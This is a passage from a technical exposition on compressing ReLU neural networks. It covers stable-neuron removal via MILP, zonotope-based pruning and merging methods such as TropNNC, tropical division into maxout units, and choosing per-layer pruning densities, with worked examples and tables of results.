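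A callback can update the objective after each discovery while the search continues, so the solver does not need to restart. The solver also gets candidate inputs with little computation by solving the relaxed problem and running the resulting input through the network. For the three-neuron network on the larger square, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) show that no neuron is stable.

On the smaller square, ISA can wrongly count all three stable neurons as having switched, because each pre-activation reaches exactly 0, where the encoding allows z to be either 0 or 1. This mistake is safe, since it only leaves the network larger than necessary, and the two separate optimizations would correct it.

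A second algorithm, LEO++, then performs LEO's deletions, merges and folds once per layer instead of once per neuron. The median speed-up over the earlier method in finding stable neurons was 83 times on MNIST, 183 on CIFAR-10 and 137 on CIFAR-100, although other parts of the paper give 81 and 100 for MNIST. The speed-up grew with network size. For MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the median rose from 77 times at width 100 to 193 at width 400.

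### How much can be removed

Ordinary training leaves almost no neurons that can be removed. In the 2020 experiments, Serra and colleagues trained 31 MNIST networks for each combination of width and training penalty, and found no stable neurons without L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty makes some neurons' weights so small relative to their biases that no permitted input can outweigh the bias. With two layers of 100 neurons, a mild penalty raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14% and made 14.9% of the neurons removable. A penalty five times as strong raised the removable share to 30.8% but lowered accuracy to 97.14%.

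All of the removed neurons were stably inactive. With the stronger penalty, the second layer also had about 58 stably active neurons, but their weight vectors could still be linearly independent because they received inputs from about 63 remaining first-layer neurons. These stably active neurons feed only ten class scores, so the K + 1 construction could replace all of them with 11.

The 2021 experiments covered networks from two layers of 100 neurons to two layers of 800 or five layers of 100, with five training runs per setting. Serra and colleagues report that about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections can be removed from sufficiently large MNIST networks without losing accuracy. The figures in their detailed results are somewhat lower: where accuracy stayed within 0.05 percentage points of the unregularized networks, the largest reductions were about 18% of the neurons and 32%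 of the connections. Removing 40% of the connections from the network with two layers of 100 neurons lowered accuracy from 97.92% to 97.64%.

The largest CIFAR-10 figure they highlight, 56% of connections, comes from a network with two layers of 100 neurons and an accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 54.3% without regularization. The percentage seems to leave out the weights from the input pixels, which are most of the network. Without them, the network has 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 11,000 weights. It lost 31% of its 200 neurons, or 62. If all of these were in the first layer, they had 6,200 outgoing weights, which is 56% of 11,000. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for the deeper networks with this penalty, so we can estimate the share of all weights removed:

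| Hidden layers of 100 | Accuracy without and with L1 | Neurons removed | Connections removed, as published | All weights removed, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.3%, 53.6% | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| 3 | 53.7%, 53.8% | 22.3% | 32% | 65% |
| 4 | 53.6%, 53.9% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 53.0%, 54.0% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 59% |

The savings in memory are therefore probably larger than the published figures. But if all the removed neurons were in the first layer, adding up each neuron's weights would have been enough to find them. The MILP only showed that the later layers had nothing to remove. With stronger penalties, the later layers also contained stable neurons.

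Exact compression removes some weights that ordinary methods miss. If magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights first, removed the same number of connections, it would keep on average 18% of those that the exact method removes.

The share of neurons that can be removed depends heavily on training. For MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons and the same nominal L1 penalty, the 2020 paper reports removing 14.9% of neurons, while the 2021 paper reports 3.4%. The stated batch sizes differ (64 and 128), but neither paper explains the gap. Strong penalties can make whole layers stable. In autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, the strongest penalty made every hidden layer stable in three or four of the five runs for each design, but the loss was much higher.

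Another option is to create stable neurons after training. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) looks for neurons that are in the same state for, say, 99% of sampled inputs, shifts their biases until they never switch, and then removes or merges them. Shifting the biases changes the network's function, so the compression is no longer exact.

### Limits of size and precision

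Solving a MILP can take exponential time. On CIFAR-10, with five layers of 100 neurons, four of the five runs at one penalty exceeded the three-hour limit. Serra and colleagues also tried skipping the MILP and treating a neuron as stable if it never changed state between active and inactive on the training set. This takes seconds and selected 32% of neurons on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. Only about 1% of these changed state on the test set, but there is no guarantee that the rest are stable on other inputs. If a neuron wrongly treated as stably active has a negative pre-activation y, each affected pre-activation or score in the next layer changes by y times the outgoing weight.

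The difficulty arises partly because most images in the domain of all possible pixel values look like noise. Restricting the domain to more realistic images can only increase the number of stable neurons. In the 2021 experiments, limiting the total brightness of MNIST images to the observed range also reduced the running time by 17.7% on average.

In convolutional networks, many neurons share the same weights, so a stably inactive neuron at one position cannot be deleted if the same filter is active elsewhere. A program can still skip computing that neuron's output. Most large language models use smooth activations, so they have no exactly stable neurons. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) instead reorders and rescales the weights of transformer blocks so that the stored file compresses better, without changing the blocks' function or the number of neurons.

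"Exact" compression is exact only in real arithmetic. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* reports that merging units that never switch off changed scores by about 0.00003 in single precision, which could change a label only if two scores were nearly tied. Solver tolerances can matter more. If a solver accepts z = 0.00001 as 0 and M is 1,000, the constraint h ≤ Mz still allows an output of 0.01. It is therefore safer to use tight values of M and to call a neuron stable only if its bound clears 0 by more than the tolerance.

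### Finding the smallest equivalent network

Removing every stable neuron does not always give the smallest possible network. On the interval from −1 to 1, neither max(0, x) nor max(0, 2x) is stable, but the second is twice the first, so one neuron can replace both.

Stargalla and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function on the whole input space. The difference between the networks is itself a network with one hidden layer, so the algorithm checks whether it is affine and, if so, whether it is zero at d + 1 suitable points. For any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one, the problem is coNP-complete. A single activation pattern can prove that two networks differ, but there is probably no equally short proof that they agree. The problem is just as hard when one network computes the zero function,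 which needs no hidden neurons. An efficient algorithm for finding the smallest equivalent network would solve this case, so such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist.

The problem remains hard when small errors are allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two networks agree to within a given tolerance on a set of inputs is also coNP-complete. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, shows that finding the fewest neurons with which two hidden layers can approximate a given ReLU network is NP-hard, even with a single input. Here the error is an integral over the input space rather than the error at the worst point. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that has a sizable bump only if the formula can be satisfied. Approximating this network takes at least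 d + 2 neurons if the bump is present and none otherwise.

These are worst-case results, and some special cases are easier. For one hidden layer of tanh units, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) gives an algorithm that always finds the smallest equivalent network. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for certain "bottleneck" designs with generic weights, but the problem is coNP-hard again if the weights can take special values. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) translates networks into formulas of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1 and rewrites them using the logic's axioms. This can prune a network exactly on any bounded box, even when no single neuron is stable, but finding the smallest equivalent network is still hard in the worst case.

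## Pruning while keeping the zonotopes close

Ordinary training leaves few neurons that we can remove without changing any score, so to prune further we have to accept some change and limit it. For a classifier with one hidden layer and two classes, we can do this by keeping the two zonotopes close to the originals. They completely determine the score difference f1 − f2, so if neither zonotope changes much, the difference doesn't either. One method deletes neurons whose generators are short, and another merges neurons whose generators are similar.

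### Deleting neurons with short generators

Alfarra and colleagues search for new weights whose generators stay near the original ones, with a penalty that pushes whole generators to zero. A neuron with incoming weights w contributes the generator c1 w to Z1 and c2 w to Z2, where c1 = u⁺ + v⁻ and c2 = v⁺ + u⁻ come from its weights u and v into the two scores. If g1 and g2 are these generators and g̃1 and g̃2 are the new ones, the method minimizes the sum over all neurons of

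½ (‖g̃1 − g1‖² + ‖g̃2 − g2‖²) + λ1‖g̃1‖ + λ2‖g̃2‖.

The penalty uses lengths instead of squared lengths, so it makes some generators exactly zero. Larger values of λ1 and λ2 remove more neurons.

The method updates one layer at a time. With the output weights fixed, the new generators are c1 w̃ and c2 w̃, and each neuron's part of the sum becomes

½ (c1² + c2²) ‖w̃ − w‖² + (λ1 c1 + λ2 c2) ‖w̃‖.

For any given length of w̃, the first term is smallest when w̃ points in the same direction as w, so only the length t remains to be chosen. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

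t = ‖w‖ − (λ1 c1 + λ2 c2) / (c1² + c2²).

If t is positive, the update shortens w to length t. Otherwise, that is, when ‖w‖ ≤ (λ1 c1 + λ2 c2) / (c1² + c2²), it deletes the neuron.

The published formula differs from the one derived above and appears to contain an error. With no penalty, the best choice is w̃ = w, but the published formula gives w multiplied by 2(c1² + c2²)/(c1 + c2), which is 2w when c1 = 1 and c2 = 0. The error can also change which neurons are deleted first. If each neuron feeds only one zonotope, with output weight c, the derived rule deletes neurons in increasing order of c‖w‖, while the published formula deletes them in increasing order of c^(3/2)‖w‖. For example, if neuron A has c = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1 and neuron B has c = 4 and ‖w‖ = 0.2, the derived rule deletes B first (0.8 against 1), but the published formula deletes A first (1 against 1.6). The derived rule is therefore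 the better one to implement.

For a neuron that feeds one zonotope, the rule c‖w‖ ≤ λ is a threshold on the length of its generator. The update shortens the generator by λ, which achieves the best possible value of the whole objective for that neuron, so updating the output weight afterward changes nothing. Alfarra and colleagues likewise report that one pass through the two layers is enough.

### Comparison with magnitude pruning

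Magnitude pruning can also remove whole neurons, starting with those that have the smallest incoming weights, but this order depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but magnitude pruning becomes less likely to remove the neuron. Its generator stays the same because the two factors cancel. Suppose one neuron has ‖w‖ = 0.1 and output weight 10, so its generator has length 1, and another has ‖w‖ = 1 and output weight 0.1, so its generator has length 0.1. Pruning by incoming weights would remove the first neuron, while the generator rule would remove the second.

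The generator rule is also imperfect, because it can keep neurons that don't affect any label. For example, a neuron with u = v = 5 adds the same amount to both scores, but the rule tends to keep it because its generator in each zonotope has length 5‖w‖. Computing the generators from u − v, as described earlier, solves this problem.

The rule also treats each neuron separately. A hundred generators of length 0.01 in the same direction are equivalent to one generator of length 1, but a threshold of 0.02 deletes all of them. The objective cannot combine them because it compares each new generator with its own original.

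In the three-neuron network, the generators have lengths 1, 1 and √2. With λ1 = λ2 = 0.5, the rule deletes no neurons but shortens every generator by 0.5. This halves the first two but shortens the third by only 35%, so class 2's wedge widens from 143 to 149 degrees. With λ1 = λ2 = 1, the rule deletes h1 and h2, and class 1 can never win. Alfarra and colleagues use one pass in their experiments to identify the weights to delete. If the surviving weights are then restored to their original values, the shortening does no harm.

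With K classes, the method uses the positive and negative weights into every score. For output weights u1 to uK and a single λ, the same derivation gives the threshold

‖w‖ ≤ λ (|u1| + ... + |uK|) / (u1² + ... + uK²).

A neuron with one output weight of size 2 has the same threshold, λ/2, as a neuron with ten output weights of size 2. Deleting the second neuron changes ten scores, and the fit term includes all ten changes, but the penalty is also ten times larger.

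### Tests on image classifiers

Alfarra and colleagues first pruned networks with two inputs and 100 to 300 hidden neurons, for which the theory holds, and found their method competitive with three forms of magnitude pruning and often better. They then pruned the fully connected layers of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They raised λ in small steps until no weights remained and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of weights pruned.

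For AlexNet, this area was 3% larger than for the other methods on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 2% larger on CIFAR-100. For VGG16, the method did about as well as the others on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Both networks could lose over 90% of the weights in these layers with little drop in accuracy.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it covers only the fully connected layers. Alfarra and colleagues chose these layers because they usually take the most memory, as they do in the original VGG16, but shrank them to suit small images. A 512-neuron layer with 512 inputs and ten outputs has about 267,000 weights, compared with about 14.7 million in VGG16's convolutional layers. Removing 90% of the fully connected weights therefore shrinks the network by less than 2%. The simple baselines also did about as well on VGG16, which suggests that most of these weights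 were easy to remove. Alfarra and colleagues say they aim to offer a new perspective and do not claim to beat the best pruning methods.

They also compared the generator method with an earlier tropical method by Smyrnis and Maragos, which approximates the Newton polytopes directly. On LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, keeping a quarter of the neurons gave 98.36% accuracy with the generator method and 91.04% with the earlier one.

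### The lottery-ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can reach similar accuracy when trained by itself. To find one, a researcher trains the large network, removes the smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to their starting values and trains again. Resetting them to new random values usually works less well.

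Alfarra and colleagues tested lottery-ticket pruning on a classifier with two inputs, 40 hidden neurons and two classes. They pruned the smallest weights, then retrained the network from its original starting values and from three kinds of new random values. At several pruning levels, they drew the convex hull of the two zonotopes. The hull's edges kept roughly the same orientation when retraining began from the original values, and changed orientation much more when it began from new ones. They take this as evidence that lottery-ticket pruning preserves the decision boundary.

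The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is a visual comparison on one small problem. A network that restarts from the same values and trains on the same data is also likely to end up with similar weights, and so a similar hull. As shown earlier, the hull is an unreliable guide to the boundary. With only two inputs, comparing the labels on a grid of points would be simpler.

A supplementary experiment compares the hull with the polytopes of the individual scores during pruning. Alfarra and colleagues write in the text that the scores' polytopes changed greatly while the boundary barely moved, but in the figure's caption that these polytopes changed far less than the hull. The drawings illustrate the theorem well but do not show why the original starting values help.

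### From distance between zonotopes to error in the scores

Matching generators one by one is stricter than necessary, because different lists of generators can produce nearly the same zonotope. *Neural Network Approximation Based on Hausdorff Distance of Tropical Zonotopes* (Misiakos, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2022) compares the zonotopes themselves, and proves that the Hausdorff distance between the vertices of the old and new zonotopes bounds the error of a compressed network with one hidden layer. *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2026) tightens the bound by using the ordinary Hausdorff distance, which includes all points of both zonotopes.

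Support functions give a short proof. Let P and Q be two polytopes with Hausdorff distance H, and let y be any vector.

1. Let p be a point of P with the largest inner product with y. The support function of P at y is then p·y.
2. By the definition of H, some point q of Q lies within H of p.
3. The support function of Q at y is at least q·y, which equals p·y − (p − q)·y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at least p·y − H‖y‖.
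4. The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives the other direction, so the two support functions differ by at most H‖y‖.

With biases, y is the vector (x, 1). If ‖x‖ is at most r, then ‖y‖ is at most ρ = √(r² + 1). Since f1 − f2 is the support function of Z1 minus that of Z2, compression changes it by at most

ρ (H(Z1, Z̃1) + H(Z2, Z̃2)).

If the network has no biases, we can replace ρ with r. For networks with several outputs, the sum of the output errors is at most ρ times the sum of the distances for every output's positive and negative zonotopes.

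The bound also applies to deleting neurons. Removing a generator g moves each point of the zonotope by at most ‖g‖, so deleting several neurons changes f1 − f2 by at most ρ times the total length of their generators.

### Merging two of the three neurons

In the three-neuron network, h1 and h2 both feed class 1. We can merge them into one neuron by adding their generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to get (1, 1). The new first score is max(0, x1 + x2), and Z1 shrinks from the unit square to its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The points of the square farthest from the diagonal are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the nearest point on the diagonal to both is (1/2, 1/2). The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.707. It would be 1 if measured between vertices only, as in the earlier bound.

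The theorem bounds the change in f1 by 0.707‖x‖. At (1, −1), f1 changes from 1 to 0 and ‖x‖ is √2, so the bound is exact there. In the quadrants where x1 and x2 have the same sign, f1 does not change.

The score difference is now max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1 − x2) = x1 + x2. The bent boundary has become the straight line x1 + x2 = 0, and class 2 has grown from a wedge of 143.1 degrees to a half-plane. The added 36.9 degrees, or 10.2% of all input directions, have switched from class 1 to class 2. For example, the scores of the input (2, −3) change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 1.

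A label cannot change if the original margin, |f1 − f2|, is larger than the error bound. Here the margin exceeds 0.707‖x‖ in 79.5% of directions. The remaining 20.5% lie within 18.4 degrees of one of the two boundary rays. Labels change on one side of each ray and stay the same on the other, so the label changes in half of the directions without a guarantee.

The margin is zero on the boundary, so however small the error bound is, some inputs close to the boundary are not guaranteed to keep their labels. If few inputs in the data have small margins, accuracy may hardly change even though the boundary has moved, possibly closer to inputs that keep their labels. A large output error can also leave every label unchanged, as when every score doubles.

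### Adding generators instead of averaging them

To compress a larger network with one output, such as f1 − f2, Fotopoulos and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Compute every neuron's generator and separate the positive ones from the negative ones, according to the sign of the output weight.
2. Group each set into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns vectors to the nearest of a chosen number of centers and moves each center to the mean of its cluster.
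3. Replace every cluster with one neuron whose incoming weights and bias are the sum of the cluster's generators.
4. Set the new neuron's output weight to 1 for a positive cluster and −1 for a negative one.

Misiakos and colleagues had used the mean of each cluster in step 3. The sum is better because the zonotope is a sum of generators. If a cluster contains n identical generators g, they contribute a segment of length n‖g‖. The sum reproduces this segment exactly, but the mean gives a segment of length ‖g‖, which leaves an error of (n − 1)‖g‖.

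The proven bounds differ in the same way. For the sum, the error in the output is at most

ρ Σ min(‖gi‖, δ),

where δ is the greatest distance from any generator to the mean of its cluster. To see why, take a vertex of the old zonotope, which is the sum of some of the generators. If it includes m of the n generators in a cluster, compare their sum with the point m/n of the way along the new segment, which is m times the cluster's mean. Each generator then contributes at most its distance from the mean. For short generators, we can move a smaller distance along the segment and contribute at most ‖gi‖ instead. No error arises in the opposite direction, since every vertex of the new zonotope is a sum of whole clusters and so belongs to the old zonotope.

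This bound is zero when the generators in each cluster are identical. The bound for the mean stays positive even then, because it still contains the total length of the generators times 1 − 1/N, where N is the size of the largest cluster.

Both bounds can be loose. In the three-neuron network, the bound for the sum is 3 × 0.707, or 2.12, but the true distance is 0.707. Both methods also give the same Hausdorff distance there. The mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which again gives a distance of 0.707 and the boundary x1 + x2 = 0. But at (1, 1) the mean halves the first score from 2 to 1, while the sum leaves it unchanged.

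The choice of clusters matters too. Fotopoulos and colleagues give the example

v(x) = max(0, −x + 5) + max(0, x + 5) + max(0, x),

whose generators, with the bias as the second coordinate, are (−1, 5), (1, 5) and (1, 0). The first two are closest together, and merging them gives 10 + max(0, x). This is constant for negative x, while v keeps growing as x falls below −5, so the error has no upper limit. Merging the second and third gives max(0, −x + 5) + max(0, 2x + 5), which is exact for large x of either sign and never off by more than 2.5. Fotopoulos and colleagues therefore leave out the biases when they form clusters but include them when they add up the generators. They also rescale the incoming weights to equal length, since parallel generators can be merged without error whatever their lengths.

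### Several outputs

In a network with several outputs, a neuron with incoming weights a (including its bias) contributes one generator per output, and all of them are multiples of a. A merged neuron's generators must also be multiples of a single vector, so they cannot match every output's ideal segment.

Fotopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their outgoing weights are 3 and 5 to the first output, and 4 and 2 to the second. The ideal merged generators would be (3, 5) for the first output and (4, 2) for the second, but a single neuron can't produce both because they are not parallel. The simplest version of their method takes the mean of the incoming weights, (0.5, 0.5), and the sum of the outgoing weights, 8 and 6. This gives the generators (4, 4) and (3, 3).

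A second version improves the merged neuron by alternating between finding the best output weights for a fixed direction and finding the best direction for fixed output weights. Both steps have simple formulas, and together they minimize the total squared distance to the ideal generators. This is the same as finding the best rank-1 approximation of a matrix whose rows are the ideal generators, which the singular value decomposition solves. In the example, the total squared distance starts at 4 and cannot fall below 3.91, so the first merge was already almost optimal. The simple version would do worse if the cluster's neurons were less alike.

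Merging is harder when neurons have output weights with different signs. Two neurons with similar incoming weights may push an output in opposite directions. Their generators then belong to different zonotopes, and a merged neuron can contribute to only one of them for that output. The published error bound for several outputs adds the full length of every generator in the other zonotope. Fotopoulos and colleagues note that there are more than a few such generators in practice, so they call the squared-distance objective a heuristic. Their bound also applies to a modified version of the algorithm that fixes these signs from the start.

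### How well merging works

The table compares four tropical methods on small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Alfarra and colleagues measured the first two, and Fotopoulos and colleagues the last two.

| Neurons kept | Smyrnis and Maragos | Alfarra and colleagues (deletion) | Misiakos and colleagues (mean) | TropNNC (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.60% | 98.84% | 98.54% | 98.54% |
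| 50% | 95.52% | 98.71% | 97.85% | 98.49% |
| 25% | 91.04% | 98.36% | 96.69% | 98.36% |
| 10% | 92.79% | 97.99% | 96.25% | 97.96% |
| 5% | 92.93% | 94.91% | 95.17% | 97.06% |

TropNNC is more accurate than the averaging method at every level of compression. With 5% of the neurons left, the gap is larger on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset, where TropNNC reaches 87.42% and averaging 81.48%, from a starting accuracy of 89.16%. On MNIST, deletion is as accurate as TropNNC until only 5% of the neurons remain, so merging seems to have a clear advantage only under extreme compression. Small gaps between the two pairs of columns are weak evidence, because the starting accuracies differ.

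Fotopoulos and colleagues also compared TropNNC with ThiNet, which uses training data to find the channels that contribute least to the next layer's input. (A channel is the set of neurons in a convolutional layer that share one filter.) ThiNet was given 5,000 training images, and neither method retrained the network. TropNNC was more accurate on fully connected MNIST networks with three hidden layers, and at least as accurate as ThiNet on small convolutional MNIST networks and AlexNet's fully connected layers. The two methods were about equally accurate on VGG's convolutional layers in tests that removed up to 30% of the channels.

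TropNNC computes its new weights without data, but the experiments used labeled images to choose among compressed networks. For every method with a random component, Fotopoulos and colleagues made five attempts and selected the network that performed best.

Their other main comparison was with CUP, which also groups similar channels but keeps only the one with the largest weights from each cluster. Both methods used a distance threshold to form the clusters, so they could remove a larger share of channels from some layers than from others. Before compression, the VGG network had 14.7 million weights and 93.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18, which has residual connections, had 11.69 million weights and 69.75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

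| Network | CUP: weights left | CUP: accuracy | TropNNC: weights left | TropNNC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6.24 million | 92.41% | 5.22 million | 93.58% |
| VGG | 4.62 million | 67.91% | 3.61 million | 93.02% |
| VGG | 3.61 million | 16.02% | 2.75 million | 91.71% |
| ResNet18 | 11.66 million | 66.80% | 11.66 million | 68.95% |
| ResNet18 | 11.49 million | 53.40% | 11.46 million | 61.30% |
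| ResNet18 | 11.17 million | 28.45% | 10.98 million | 41.65% |

When VGG is pruned to 3.61 million weights, TropNNC keeps almost all of the network's accuracy, while CUP is only slightly better than guessing. The alternating updates account for part of this result. With three rounds of updates, accuracy was 91.2% at 2.52 million weights, compared with 86.2% at 2.75 million without them.

On ResNet18, TropNNC is better than CUP but not good enough to use without retraining. Removing 2% of the weights and 11% of the arithmetic operations reduces accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Fotopoulos and colleagues suspect that the residual connections cause this loss, because compressing only the correction that a block adds to its input may discard the wrong directions. They say this hypothesis still needs testing. Their numerical example doesn't support it, because the example contains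 an arithmetic mistake (1 − 3/4 appears as −1/4), and after correction the two approximations they compare have equal errors.

### Replacing a hidden layer with a few maxout units

A compressed network can use units other than ReLU neurons. In *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division*, Kordonis and Maragos (2025) replace a hidden layer with maxout units, each of which returns the largest of a few affine functions. They use a tropical version of division with remainder. The quotient of 17 by 5 is 3, the largest whole number whose product with 5 does not exceed 17. Similarly, the quotient of two tropical polynomials p and d is the largest tropical polynomial q for which q + d never exceeds p. The remainder is the smallest tropical polynomial r for which max(q + d, r) = p.

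Smyrnis and Maragos (2019), in *Tropical Polynomial Division and Neural Networks*, had developed an approximate form of this division for integer slopes. Kordonis and Maragos allow real slopes and prove that the quotient and remainder are unique. The quotient is the largest convex function that stays at or below p − d. For example, dividing max(−2x − 1, 1, x + 1, 3x − 3) by max(x, 2x − 1) gives the quotient max(−3x − 1, 1 − x, 1 − x/2, x − 2) and the remainder x + 1. (The paper has −3x + 1 as the quotient's first term, a misprint.) The quotient can have a non-integer slope, here −1/2, even when p and d have only integer slopes.

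To compress a classifier, they write its output as g1 − g2, where g1 and g2 are the support functions of the two zonotopes, and divide each function by 0. In tropical algebra 0 plays the role of 1, so the exact quotient is the original function and saves nothing. The compression comes from an approximate algorithm that allows only a few terms, say three to ten. It works with a sample of inputs:

1. Assign each input to the term that is largest there.
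2. For each term, solve a linear program that raises it as far as possible on its own inputs without exceeding the original function at any sampled input.
3. Repeat until the groups stop changing or a limit is reached.

The total error on the sample never increases between rounds, but the result depends on the initial grouping, so Kordonis and Maragos recommend trying several. Geometrically, the algorithm replaces a zonotope that may have very many vertices with the convex hull of a few points inside it. It chooses these points to fit the sampled inputs, so unlike merging, it needs some data.

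They compressed a layer of 1,024 neurons with 2,048 inputs in a CIFAR-10 network, using 200 training images. To tell two classes apart, two maxout units with three or five terms each could replace the layer with little loss of accuracy. Five terms per unit require about 20,500 weights, just under 1% of the original 2.1 million. With all ten classes, more terms did not improve accuracy, probably because the algorithm got stuck in poor local solutions.

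Their improved ten-class versions pass the new units' outputs to a small additional ReLU network. When very few parameters remained, these versions worked better than networks pruned by removing the neurons with the smallest weights. But the additional network has to be trained, while the pruned networks were not retrained, so part of the advantage may come from training.

### Why the methods are heuristic in deep networks

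The theorem about two zonotopes applies to a hidden layer whose outputs feed directly into the class scores. In a deeper network, Alfarra and colleagues apply their method to each pair of consecutive layers. Every pair except the last outputs the pre-activations of another hidden layer. Keeping the zonotopes of such a pair close keeps those pre-activations close, but it does not directly control the decision boundary. A small change in a pre-activation may have no effect because the neuron stays inactive, or a large effect because later layers amplify it. If three later layers can each stretch a change by a factor of 5, an error of 0.01 can grow to 1.25.

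Fotopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for deep networks that accounts for this. It multiplies each layer's error by the sizes of the later weight matrices and by a factor for how much the earlier layers can enlarge the input. The bound assumes that the neurons in each cluster are very similar, which becomes less true as compression increases, and it contains an unspecified constant raised to a power that grows with depth. It therefore shows how errors can build up but does not give a usable error estimate for a particular network. The true error is usually much smaller than the bound, because the worst case requires one input to cause the largest possible error in every layer and these errors to reinforce each other.

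Smooth activations weaken the guarantee further. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17, so the method can treat a GELU network as a ReLU network with an added error in each output of up to 0.17 times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. For an output with 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.05, the error could reach 8.5, which would exceed most classifiers' margins.

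## Choosing how much to prune from each layer

The generator methods determine which neurons in a layer to remove or merge, but pruning a deep network also requires choosing how much to remove from each layer. The simplest rule gives every layer the same density, which is the fraction of weights kept. In *Getting Away with More Network Pruning*, Cai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) instead choose the densities that keep an upper bound on the number of regions as high as possible. Density affects the number of regions because setting weights to zero tends to lower the rank of a weight matrix, and a low rank limits how many regions a layer can create.

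### How zeros limit the number of regions

The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent rows it has. If a layer's weight matrix has rank k, its pre-activations vary along only k directions of the input, so its n cuts make at most C(n, 0) + ... + C(n, k) regions. For three neurons with two inputs, the maximum at rank 2 is 7 regions, which any three lines in general position make. At rank 1 all the cuts are parallel, so they make at most 1 + 3 = 4 regions. At rank 0 no neuron depends on the input, so there is one region.

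Suppose we keep each of this layer's six weights with probability 1/2. Of the 64 equally likely patterns of zeros, 46 give rank 2, 17 give rank 1 and one gives rank 0, so the expected bound is (46 × 7 + 17 × 4 + 1)/64, or about 6.1. With random values for the biases and the remaining weights, the actual number of regions averages only 4.6. The bound is higher because zeros can remove regions without lowering the rank. A neuron with no weights left makes no cut, and two neurons that keep only their weight on x1 make parallel cuts. In the three-neuron network, setting h3's weight on x1 to zero leaves the rank at 2 but moves h3's cut onto h2's, which reduces the number of regions from six to four.

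Very sparse matrices rarely have full rank. If n weights remain at random positions in an n × n matrix, the matrix can have full rank only if every row and column contains exactly one of those weights. The probability of this is n!/C(n², n), which is 7% for n = 3 and about one in 4.8 million for n = 10.

### The bound for several layers

Let layer l have nl neurons, and let Pl(k) be the probability that its weight matrix has rank k at the chosen density. Rl(d) is the bound on the number of regions that layers l to L can create when the input to layer l varies in d dimensions. For the last hidden layer,

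R_L(d) = Σk P_L(k) Σj C(n_L, j), with j from 0 to min(k, d).

For every earlier layer,

Rl(d) = Σk Pl(k) Σj C(nl, j) · Rl+1(min(nl − j, d, k)), with the same limits on j.

In words, layer l divides the space into a limited number of regions, and the later layers divide each of these further. The number of active neurons in layer l limits how finely the later layers can divide a region, as in the earlier bound for unpruned networks, but now the rank limits this too. The bound uses the most favorable case, in which as many neurons as possible are active: all of them in one region, all but one in nl regions, and so on. Averaging over the possible ranks makes it an expected bound, so a network whose zeros happen to fall in a favorable pattern can have more regions than the bound.

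In a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, the first layer at full rank makes seven regions: one with three active neurons, three with two and three with one. The second layer can divide each of the four regions with at least two active neurons into seven parts and each of the other three into four, so the bound on the total number of regions is 4 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 40. If the second layer's rank falls to 1, the bound is 7 × 4 = 28. If the first layer's rank falls to 1 instead, the bound is 4 × 4 = 16, because everything after the first layer then varies in only one dimension.

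### Choosing two densities

Cai and colleagues apply the bound to networks with two fully connected hidden layers and leave the output weights unpruned. With n0 inputs and an overall density p, the two densities must satisfy

p1 n0 n1 + p2 n1 n2 = p (n0 n1 + n1 n2),

so choosing p1 also determines p2. The procedure is:

1. Estimate the rank probabilities for a given pair of densities. Fill matrices of the right shapes with random numbers, set random entries to zero and compute the ranks. Start with 50 matrices per layer and continue until there are 50 for every value between the lowest and highest rank found.
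2. Compute the bound for equal densities and for the two extremes, which prune as much as possible from one layer or the other. Fit a quadratic curve through the three values and find its maximum.
3. If this maximum does not prune more from the layer with more weights, try evenly spaced densities for that layer, from p down to its extreme, and keep the one with the highest bound.
4. Remove the smallest weights from each layer of the trained network until it reaches its density.
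5. Fine-tune the network by training it again, in their experiments for 15 epochs.

The larger layer should usually lose a larger share of its weights. In an MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, for example, the first layer has 78,400 weights and the second has 10,000. If pruning keeps 1% of the weights in each layer, a first-layer neuron keeps about eight incoming weights on average, but a second-layer neuron keeps only one. If the pruning is random, about 37 second-layer neurons have no incoming weights, and the layer's weight matrix has a rank of about 54. Keeping 300 fewer weights in the first layer and 300 more in the second changes the densities to 0.6% and 4%, and leaves only two or three neurons in the whole network without incoming weights.

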